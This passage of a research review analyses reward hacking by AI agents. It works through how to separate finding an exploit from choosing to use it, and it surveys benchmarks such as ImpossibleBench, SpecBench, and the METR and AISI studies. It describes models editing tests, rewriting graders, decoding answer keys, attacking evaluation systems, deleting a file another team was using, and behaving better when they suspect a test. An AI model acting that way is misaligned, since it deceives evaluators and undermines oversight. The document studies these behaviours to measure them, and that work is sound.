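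The comparison is consistent with P(find) rising from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. To resolve this kind of ambiguity, Abaluck and Adams-Prassl assume that people consider every option once the price of their current one is extreme. The last row applies the same idea. Adding two hours to both routes leaves the difference between them unchanged, so if the agent now always finds the exploit, its 50% gaming rate equals P(choose | find). Dividing the original 20% gaming rate by 50% gives an original P(find) of 40%.

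Some of these assumptions are doubtful for an AI agent. A weak model may never find an exploit, however long the honest work takes. Saving ten minutes may also matter more on a twenty-minute task than on a two-hour one. And if the difficulty of the work doesn't affect how the agent searches, its responses will be symmetric even if it often misses the exploit. Asymmetry is therefore evidence that the agent missed options, but its absence isn't evidence that the agent knew them all.

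Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method on 149 Yale students, who made 7,450 choices from random subsets of ten goods in the university bookstore. The researchers made expensive goods appear more often. A standard model, fitted as if all ten goods were always on offer, gave an estimate of −0.054 for the effect of price on preference. Using the actual subsets gave −0.173, more than three times as large. Their method, using only the choices and prices, gave −0.196 or −0.157, depending on how they fitted it. It also estimated the effect of price on a good's chance of appearing at about 0.13 to 0.14, against a true value of 0.15. However, the goods appeared according to the rule that the method assumes, and an AI agent's discoveries may not follow that rule.

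### Knowledge of a tax credit

Another approach is to compare people with different knowledge. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) is a US payment to low earners that is much larger for those with children. It rises with earnings up to a point and later falls, so people who understand the schedule can aim for the earnings that bring the largest refund. In *Using Differences in Knowledge across Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Friedman and Saez (2013) measured knowledge in each ZIP code by the share of people who manipulated their reported self-employment income to get the largest refund. This share varied a lot between areas.

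They then looked at wages around the birth of a child, when parents' eligibility changes. Compared with parents in areas where few people knew the schedule, parents in areas where many did changed their wage earnings sharply to get larger refunds. Having a baby affects earnings for many other reasons, but those should apply in both kinds of area. Parents who don't know how the credit depends on earnings can't aim for a larger one, so the low-knowledge areas show roughly what would have happened without the incentive.

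A made-up example shows how this separates knowing from wanting. Suppose 10% of parents in one area and 60% in another understand the schedule, and 5% and 15% respectively change their earnings in the direction that raises the refund. The second area has 50 percentage points more parents who know the schedule and 10 points more who respond, so about 20% of those who know it act on it. The other 3% of parents in each area would have changed their earnings anyway. This calculation assumes that parents in the two areas are equally ready to respond once they know.

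The measure of knowledge is weak because it is itself a rate of gaming. A Zip code might have little manipulation because its residents are honest or afraid of an audit, even if they know how to manipulate their income. The wage results help because working more hours for a larger refund isn't dishonest, so people who are reluctant to misreport income could still do it. An AI researcher who used one exploit to measure a model's knowledge of another would still have this problem, because an aversion to cheating would probably reduce the model's use of both.

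The closest equivalent in AI would be to take copies of one model and train some of them on plain documentation that mentions an exploit, which keeps the copies' other skills similar. Training on examples of cheating wouldn't work as well, because in *Countdown-Code* such examples seem to have made models more prone to using other exploits too.

### Showing the exploit

AI researchers can also just tell a model about the exploit. If disclosure changes only what the model knows,

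P(find) = gaming rate without disclosure / gaming rate with disclosure.

For the strong model, that is 40% / 50% = 80%. The model must notice the disclosed exploit and be able to carry it out, or the rate with disclosure will be too low. Disclosure must also leave the model's willingness to use the exploit unchanged. There is good reason to doubt this, since Vaid's agents copied a cheat far more often when its label suggested approval. A model might also game less if it takes the disclosure as a sign that researchers are testing it. Claude Fable 5.2 gamed less when its prompt mentioned a benchmark.

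These side effects could change the division of credit considerably. Suppose disclosure works as intended on the weak model but the strong one reads more into it:

| Effect of disclosure on the strong model | Gaming rate with disclosure | Implied P(find) | Credit to finding, splitting the joint part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informs it | 50% | 80% | 71% |
| Also seems to permit cheating | 80% | 50% | 49% |
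| Also makes it suspect a test | 42% | 95% | 80% |

If suspicion pushed the rate with disclosure below 40%, the implied P(find) would exceed 100%, so researchers would at least know that something was wrong. They would have no such warning of an unintended permission.

The exploit researchers show a model may also differ from the one it would have found itself. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, Claude Opus 4.7 adopted one exploit far more often than the other, so the choice of example could easily matter more than the model's strength. One precaution is to collect the exploits a model discovers on its own and show them, in the same form, to fresh copies of that model, though these will still tend to be the exploits that are easier to discover.

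### Letting the model try many times

Repeating an experiment with a fresh copy of the model each time only measures the gaming rate more precisely, because each copy has to find the exploit again. Repetition is more informative if the model remembers earlier attempts. Suppose an agent that hasn't yet found the exploit finds it with probability f on each attempt and never forgets it, and suppose that it uses a known exploit with probability c. Its gaming rate on attempt n is then

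c × (1 − (1 − f)ⁿ).

The gaming rate starts at f × c and climbs toward c with repeated attempts. The weak model, with f = 20% and c = 30%, would game in 6% of first attempts, 20% of fifth attempts and 27% of tenth attempts. The strong model would go from 40% to 48% on the second attempt and level off near 50%. The final level therefore estimates c, how often a model uses the exploit once it has found it, given the exploit's current drawbacks. The starting level divided by the final level estimates f, or P(find).

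This method fails if repetition changes the agent's choice. An agent that has cheated successfully has learned that the exploit works and that nobody punished it. It may also repeat its previous answer out of habit. Either would raise the final level and make the estimate of P(find) too low. If some agents can never find the exploit, the rate levels off early, and those agents look as if they found it and chose not to use it.

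Fresh copies can help when a model either always finds the exploit on a given task or never does. The strong model would then game about half the time on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. If finding the exploit depended on chance on every task, the model would game about 40% of the time on all of them. Researchers could distinguish these patterns with a few dozen attempts per task. But the tasks it never games could also include some where it finds an exploit and never uses it.

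### Asking the model about the grader

A more direct method is to test the model's knowledge by questioning it. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) did this throughout training in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, and they call the ability they measured PRIME, after the paper's title. They trained language models with RL on programming problems and rewarded them for passing an incomplete set of tests that had three known exploits, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything. They used a complete set of tests, which did not affect the reward, to check whether each program worked.

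At intervals, the researchers gave the model a problem and a finished program, and asked whether the program was correct, whether it would pass a limited set of tests, and how it could pass those tests without solving the problem. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The *PRIME score* is the share of exploits in a fixed set for which the model scored at least 4 on all three answers.

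In the main experiment, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder began to judge correctness at around step 27 of training, to predict what the tests would accept at around step 47, and to explain exploits at around step 103. It didn't game frequently until about step 164. The score also helped to predict gaming. Among versions of the model that gamed in under 5% of attempts, those with low scores gamed in 5% of attempts twenty steps later, while those with high scores gamed in 37%.

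The most useful result comes from changing the reward partway through training. At step 180, when the model had a PRIME score of 0.74 and gamed in about 40% of attempts, the researchers began training copies of it under different rewards.

| Reward after step 180 | PRIME score | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tests (honest reward) | about 0.73 | fell to 3% |
| Random numbers | fell toward 0.15 | 4–7% |

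Both copies gamed at similarly low rates, but the copy trained on the honest reward could still explain the exploits, while the other had largely lost that ability. When the researchers brought back the exploitable tests, the copy trained on the honest reward took 22 steps to reach a 25% gaming rate, compared with 164 the first time. This is good evidence that a model can stop using exploits without forgetting them.

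It's weaker evidence about P(find), because the questions present a finished exploit, and recognising that a program cheats is easier than thinking of the cheat. Under the honest reward, the model may have stopped thinking of exploits during its own attempts even though it could explain one when asked. The final question also hints that there may be something to find.

To see how much this matters, we can treat the PRIME score as if it were P(find). The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model ended training with a score of 0.10 and a gaming rate of 8%, and the 14-billion model with 0.78 and 65%. Dividing the rates by the scores gives a P(choose | find) of 80% for the small model and 83% for the large one, so finding would account for about 97% of the rise. But gaming and the ability to explain it grow together during training, and a small model may simply be worse at answering questions. Models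 can also use an exploit without understanding it. At step 40, for example, the model submitted the object that equals anything and thought it had solved the problem.

Among the models compared by size, family and type of training, Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score, 0.82, but gamed in only 48% of attempts. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its safety training prevented some of the gaming.

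Reading a model's reasoning instead of questioning it would miss some of what it knows, since about a third of the understanding of exploits that questioning revealed was absent from the written reasoning. Asking a model to invent exploits, and then running them, would test discovery better than asking it to explain finished ones. EleutherAI's request to look for exploits came close to this. The resulting estimate of P(find) could still be too high if the model searches harder when asked than it normally would, or too low if it hides what it knows.

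### Varying disclosure, difficulty and strength together

A better experiment would give weak and strong models the same tasks in easy and hard versions, with and without disclosure. The exploit should stay the same throughout, and researchers should supply it as working code, so that using it takes every model about the same effort. These made-up results extend the original example:

| Model | Honest work | Gaming without disclosure | Gaming with disclosure | Implied P(find) |
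|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | easy | 6% | 30% | 20% |
| Weak | hard | 15% | 50% | 30% |
| Strong | easy | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Strong | hard | 54% | 60% | 90% |

With disclosure, every model knows the exploit, so the weak model's rise in gaming from 30% to 50% on harder work comes from choosing the exploit more often. Without disclosure, its gaming rises 2.5-fold, from 6% to 15%. The same change in choosing accounts for a factor of 1.67, and a 1.5-fold increase in how often the model finds the exploit accounts for the rest. A researcher who varied only difficulty would have attributed the whole increase to the effort honest work takes.

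The same task is usually less work for the stronger model, so the researchers should choose hard versions on which the strong model takes about as long, and succeeds about as often, as the weak model does on the easy versions. Comparing the strong model on hard tasks with the weak model on easy ones then holds honest effort roughly constant. With disclosure, the weak model games in 30% of easy tasks and the strong one in 60% of hard tasks. Since neither route takes the strong model less effort than the weak one, this difference points to greater willingness to game. On the easy tasks alone, the gap is only 20 points, because the strong model has less work to avoid.

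That conclusion still depends on both models reading the disclosure in the same way. A further group could receive a note from the same source, in the same tone, saying that programs can pass the tests without solving the problem but not explaining how. If this note raises gaming nearly as much as the full disclosure does, it either works as permission or makes the model search harder, and the logs may help to show which. Researchers should also instruct each model, in a separate set of runs, to use the exploit, to confirm that it can.

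The experiment would need a lot of runs, ideally spread over many tasks. With 1,000 independent attempts in each cell, the weak model's implied P(find) of 20% on easy tasks would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the margin would be about 17 points, giving a range of roughly 3% to 37%.

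## What comparisons of weaker and stronger models show

In most published comparisons of AI models, researchers report one gaming rate per model. They don't tell the models about an exploit or include a matched set of harder tasks. The results can show whether stronger models game more, but not how much of any increase comes from finding exploits and how much from choosing to use them.

### Whether stronger models game more

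In an evidence review written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, Rogero argues that more capable models game in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. Rogero calls the results "mixed" on whether more capable models game more often.

The argument about sophistication rests on a series of incidents. Early learning systems stumbled on simple tricks, such as a simulated boat that circled to collect bonuses and never finished its race. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answer key online and decode it. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times. In July, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

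The boat's controller could not have decoded an answer key, so the incidents are good evidence that capability makes more exploits available. They are weaker evidence about how quickly this happens, because part of the growth in sophistication may reflect better defences. Evaluators close the simple exploits they notice, so the cheats that remain are bound to look more elaborate. Rogero describes agents that switched to other commands when developers blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub.

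Rogero cites studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models game more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, found that they generally did, except among OpenAI's GPT models. On the ImpossibleBench benchmark, more capable models also generally gamed more, except among Anthropic's Claude models. Each family was an exception in only one of the two studies, which is odd if capability itself drives gaming. In SpecBench, more capable models gamed less. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way.

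METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes o3 rewriting the function that graded it and searching the running program for an answer the grader had already computed. METR had the impression that o3 did such things substantially more often than earlier models, but hadn't measured how often the earlier models did them.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written specification. In one task, the correct count is 2, but the altered test expects 3. The researchers told the agents that the specification took priority and not to modify the tests. An agent could therefore pass only by cheating, so its pass rate measures how often it cheated.

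A "one-off" alteration replaces one expected value in a test with a wrong one, and a "conflicting" alteration adds a second test that contradicts an existing one. On tasks from SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix bugs in real software projects, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off versions and 54% of the conflicting ones. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7.

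Stronger models usually find honest work easier, but that can't explain these differences, because no model can pass these tasks honestly. The differences must come from how well models find exploits, how well they carry them out, or how readily they use them.

The agents didn't have to search much to find an exploit, because they could read and overwrite the test files, and the instruction not to modify those files pointed to the most obvious cheat. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated by modifying the tests in over 79% of the cases where they passed.

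Zhong and colleagues counted a cheat only if it worked, so the measured cheating rate depends partly on how well an agent carries out an exploit. An agent that special-cases the one false test still has to pass the others, often by fixing the original bug. Skill at honest programming therefore raises the measured rate. If two agents each try to cheat on 60% of tasks, and one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 50%, their measured rates will be 54% and 30%. Some of the rise in measured cheating with capability could occur this way, without any change in how often agents decide to cheat.

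Differences between the Claude models are harder to explain by skill. Opus 4.1 was a better programmer than Sonnet 3.7 but cheated less, even though both had access to the same test files and neither had a realistic chance of succeeding honestly. The most likely reason is that Anthropic had trained the newer models to be less willing to cheat.

### What the option to stop changed

In the main experiment, agents had to keep going for a fixed number of turns and got feedback after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task by submitting a short message that flagged it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

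The message gave the agent a new, quick way to finish, without hiding any exploit or making one harder to use. At least for the two OpenAI models, most of the cheating seems to have depended on having no acceptable way to give up. This fits the claim that optimizers game proxies because it takes less effort, if we count continuing to fail as part of the effort of being honest. The new instruction may also have made clear that the researchers preferred a report to a pass.

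*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe and chess, where GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less against a computer opponent when the environment offered a viable alternative. The researchers interpret this as a rough weighing of benefits and drawbacks.

### How many exploits a model uses

ImpossibleBench also reports similar cheating rates for models that used different ranges of exploits. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, o3 49% and Opus 4.1 50%. GPT-5 and o3 used four kinds of cheat, each in more than 14% of their successful cases. They edited tests, special-cased inputs, redefined the equality operator so that every comparison returned true, and counted calls to a function so that it could give different answers to the same input. Opus 4.1 relied mainly on editing tests.

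When Zhong and colleagues made the test files read-only, cheating fell especially sharply for models like Opus 4.1. The other three methods still worked, so models that used them could keep cheating. Knowing four exploits did little to raise the cheating rate while the easiest one was available, but it mattered once the researchers had blocked that one. The argument about patching predicts this result, which means a comparison in an unpatched environment can understate the effect of wider search.

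### Tasks that honest work can complete

*SpecBench* has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. Its visible tests check features one at a time, and its hidden tests combine them. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check table joins and row grouping separately, and a hidden test might use both in one query. A correct program would pass both sets, so the benchmark measures gaming as the gap between the two pass rates.

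Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models passed many more of the hidden ones, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller. Strength here means the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which is a crude guide to programming ability.

The gap does shrink as models become more capable, but this may have little to do with gaming. The gap includes deliberate exploits, but also features that worked alone and failed together. A weak programmer who honestly tries to build a database but can't get its parts to work together will have a large gap, while a strong programmer who succeeds will have none. We would therefore expect this trend even if no model ever used an exploit.

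The finding on length has the same problem. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Agents may be more likely to take shortcuts on longer tasks, but longer programs also have more places where the connections between parts can fail.

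SpecBench comes closer to testing search breadth when it holds the agent fixed and compares three strategies for exploring. AIDE develops several versions of a program in parallel branches. The other two refine a single version step by step, and one of these, Autoresearch, keeps whichever version has scored best on the visible tests.

With OpenAI's agent, Codex, branching gave the best results on the hidden tests, and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, branching produced the largest gap. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points with every strategy. More steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. So a broader search had no consistent effect, perhaps because it found better designs as well as designs that merely scored well.

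### Whether capability helps with both kinds of route

ImpossibleBench and SpecBench together suggest that capability helps an agent find and carry out exploits but also makes honest work easier. Gaming rises when honest work can't succeed, because only the help with exploits then matters. Otherwise, the help with honest work may matter more, as in the earlier example of a stronger system that found more exploits but gamed less.

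The explanation does not easily account for the exceptions. It predicts that newer Claude models should cheat more than Sonnet 3.7 on ImpossibleBench, but they cheated less. Cursor's results are also hard to explain, because agents can complete ordinary coding benchmarks honestly, yet most of the stronger models still gamed them more. In one audit that Rogero cites, Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved a known solution for 63% of the bugs it fixed on such a benchmark. The explanation could still hold if retrieval became easier faster than programming did as models improved, but without measurements of both, that defense could be used for any result.

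*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers a different kind of task, in which a model must find a hidden code by breaking into a simulated computer system. The model may attack only certain targets, and AISI counts it as cheating if the model attacks others or breaks another rule, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. A second language model read the records and flagged attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. Every model sometimes attempted to cheat, but there was no clear trend with capability. AISI concludes that the details of a model's training, including its alignment training, have a large effect.

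| | Can honest work succeed? | What counts as gaming | Trend as capability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench | no | passing the altered tests | mostly up, but down among Claude models |
| SpecBench | yes | gap between visible and hidden tests | down |
| AISI | usually | any attempt that the monitor flags | none clear |

The contrast between the first two rows can't confirm the explanation, because the studies differ in what they count as well as in whether honest work can succeed. AISI avoided the problem of counting only successful cheats and found no trend. Perhaps the two effects of capability cancel out, or neither is large compared with the effect of training. To find out, researchers could give the same models altered and unaltered versions of the same tasks and count attempts in both.

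One of AISI's tasks was impossible because staff had misconfigured it. The model working on it kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. It is only one case, but it fits the idea that agents turn to more drastic exploits when honest work fails.

### Prompts

The prompt can also change how models compare. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting versions of their shorter programming tasks. The loosest told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to shape its code around the tests.

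GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of tasks with the loosest prompt. With the strictest, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The two models therefore seem about equally prone to cheating if only the loose prompt is used, but o3 seems about 33 times as prone if only the strict one is. Each model had the same abilities under both prompts, and its scores on the unaltered tasks hardly changed. Part of the difference may come from how the models interpreted the prompts, because an agent told to pass all the tests could reasonably think that the user wanted it to do so.

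METR found o3 much less responsive. On one task, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt. It did so in 16 runs again when the prompt added "Please do not cheat", and in 19 when the prompt asked it to use only the methods that the designer probably intended. Unlike the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt, neither addition told o3 what to do if it couldn't get a good score honestly. With only 20 runs per prompt, though, METR could have detected only a large effect.

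Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compared three prompts across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest, but four models cheated more under anti-cheating prompts. The prompts also changed how models cheated, shifting them from searching the web to probing the evaluation's own systems.

### Tasks and tools

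The choice of task can matter even more than the prompt. METR caught o3 gaming in 0.7% of runs on the HCAST task set and over 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed in every run. The model was the same, so its capability can't explain any of this difference.

METR suggests several explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have led the model to consider doing so. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the two sets of tasks used different scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. A visible scoring function affects which exploits are available to the model, harder tasks increase the effort that honest work takes, and scaffolding could affect either. METR's two methods of detecting cheats also differed between the sets.

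GPT-5's cheating rate shows a similar spread within ImpossibleBench. The model cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, the agents had more tools and several files to work on.

Differences this large within one model make it risky to compare a weak model's rate in one paper with a strong model's rate in another. Ulurmak and Kurban avoided such comparisons in their survey when the protocols differed enough to change what the rate measured. The same problem arises within a single benchmark if a task is difficult for the weak model and routine for the strong one, because a model that hardly ever games at one level of difficulty may game more often at another, as Thaman's results on standard and hard tasks showed.

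### Models before and after reasoning training

Comparisons are more informative when the weaker and stronger models share a starting point. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined four pairs of open models, including DeepSeek V3 and R1. In each pair, developers made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, mainly on problems with checkable answers.

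The researchers built eight settings, five of which don't involve coding. In one setting, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent can withhold the rating link from angry customers. In a third, the instructions for one of several data-entry jobs are missing, and the agent can invent an answer that passes a loose check. Earlier public benchmarks, such as ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie, by Gabor and colleagues, cover a narrower set of coding exploits.

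The model with reasoning training gamed more in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the first model had already learned from other models' written reasoning. The average increase was 301% in the three coding settings, against 43% in the other five. (The researchers count data entry as coding.)

Some of this was probably a gain in ability. The models without reasoning training had trouble making progress in the more complicated settings, including data entry, and sometimes never got far enough to game. The 301% figure therefore reflects both how often models had the chance to game and how willing they were to take it.

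Two of the settings avoid this difficulty because they disclose the exploit to the model. Both are multiple-choice questions, so carrying out the exploit takes no skill. In one, the prompt tells the model which wrong answer will score highest. In the other, the model chooses between a misaligned action with a high reward and an aligned action without one. Averaged over the pairs, reasoning training increased gaming in all but one setting, and so in at least one of these two. The training therefore changed how the models chose, not only what they could find or carry out.

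It isn't clear why the training had this effect. The models may have earned rewards for gaming during training, or they may have learned more generally to take into account how an answer will be scored. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models with reasoning training more often mentioned facts relevant to gaming, such as that a made-up answer would still earn full marks. But the other models may have noticed the same facts without writing them down.

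### More reasoning at test time

The same researchers also varied how much each of six models could reason before acting. Unlike reasoning training, this leaves a model's knowledge and training unchanged. For Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit was 2,480 tokens (pieces of words) at the low setting and 16,000 at the high one. A model with more room to reason can consider more options, so raising the limit is a fairly direct way to increase search breadth.

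All six models gamed more at the high reasoning setting, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model had at least one task in which more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales task, the Claude models gamed less when they reasoned more, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gamed more. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with no reasoning as at any other level.

Letting a trained model reason longer had a small and inconsistent effect on gaming. The effect should have been sizeable if reasoning training increased gaming mainly by widening the search, which suggests that the training did something else as well. Longer reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it also gives the model time to decide against using it, and the results for Claude look more like the second effect.

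This is only weak evidence against wider search as a cause in general. The study deliberately used exploits that don't require strong abilities, so that it could compare many models. If a model already notices the exploit in nearly every run, extra search can add almost nothing. The same increase in reasoning could have a much larger effect in an environment where the exploit is well hidden.

Comparisons of gaming rates are also limited because a rate that counts only successful cheats depends partly on a model's ability to solve the problems honestly, as in ImpossibleBench. In both the easy and hard coding settings, one test expects a wrong output, so no honest program can pass all the tests. Yet models had some of their highest gaming rates on the easy problems and lower rates on the hard ones, probably because a successful cheat also has to pass the remaining tests, which is more difficult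 on hard problems.

### Older models that needed a nudge

In the chess experiment mentioned earlier, which Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research published in 2025, language models had to beat a powerful chess engine. Ward quotes figures from the revised paper in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026). OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won by normal play. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

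Older models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, didn't hack by default. They started hacking when the researchers told them normal play wouldn't work.

The older models could work out a hack and carry it out at least some of the time, since they hacked the game after a nudge that didn't describe an exploit. Without the nudge, they either didn't look for a hack or weren't inclined to use one. The progression from GPT-4o to o1-preview to o3 is therefore not good evidence that stronger models find exploits that weaker ones can't.

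The older models may have needed the nudge to recognize that they were going to lose, while o3 could infer this on its own. In that case, the newer models game more because they are better at predicting when honest work will fail. Capability would then increase gaming in a way that neither wider search nor easier exploits fully explains. The nudge may also have prompted the older models to search for other ways to win, or suggested that cheating was acceptable. Differences in chess skill can't explain the pattern, because none of these models had any practical chance of winning by honest play.

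### Wide gaps between strong models

The most recent comparison, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 and covers 20 models. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes some rates from news reports by InternetUA and by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
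|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, the four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide, from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the order of neighbouring models means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

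A difference in how often the models find exploits could hardly explain that gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed in 62.8% of runs, so it must have found an exploit in at least that many. If GPT-6.2 Astra used the exploits it found as readily as Flash did, its rate of 0.8% would mean that it found one in at most 1.3% of runs. Such a low rate is hard to believe for a strong model, especially since some of the cheats take no ingenuity. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, which any agent able to delete files could do.

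If Astra instead found exploits at least as often as Flash, it used at most 1.3% of those it found, while Flash used at least 62.8%. The ratio of their gaming rates then implies that Flash was at least 78 times as likely as Astra to use an exploit it had found.

Some of that difference could arise because weaker models find it harder to do the work honestly. "Flash" is Google's name for its lighter and faster models, and Flash may struggle with tasks that Astra completes easily. But this explanation is less convincing for models that are closer in strength. Gray Swan's reports on Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are dated a day apart, and Neon cheated ten times as often. Both are recent models from leading developers, so they seem unlikely to differ much in their ability to do ordinary office and software tasks. Differences in training, and in the resulting willingness to cheat, are a better explanation.

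The human professionals who tried METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well and could presumably have thought of some of the exploits that o3 used, but METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way. METR adds that they had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.

Gray Swan's cheating rates also fell between some older and newer models from the same developer. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and the Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%. Better training against cheating would explain this, as would honest work becoming easier for newer models. Newer models may also be better at recognising a test. In the earlier experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut far less often when its prompt mentioned a benchmark. A model that behaves well only when it suspects an evaluation would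 look willing to work honestly in any tracker of this kind.
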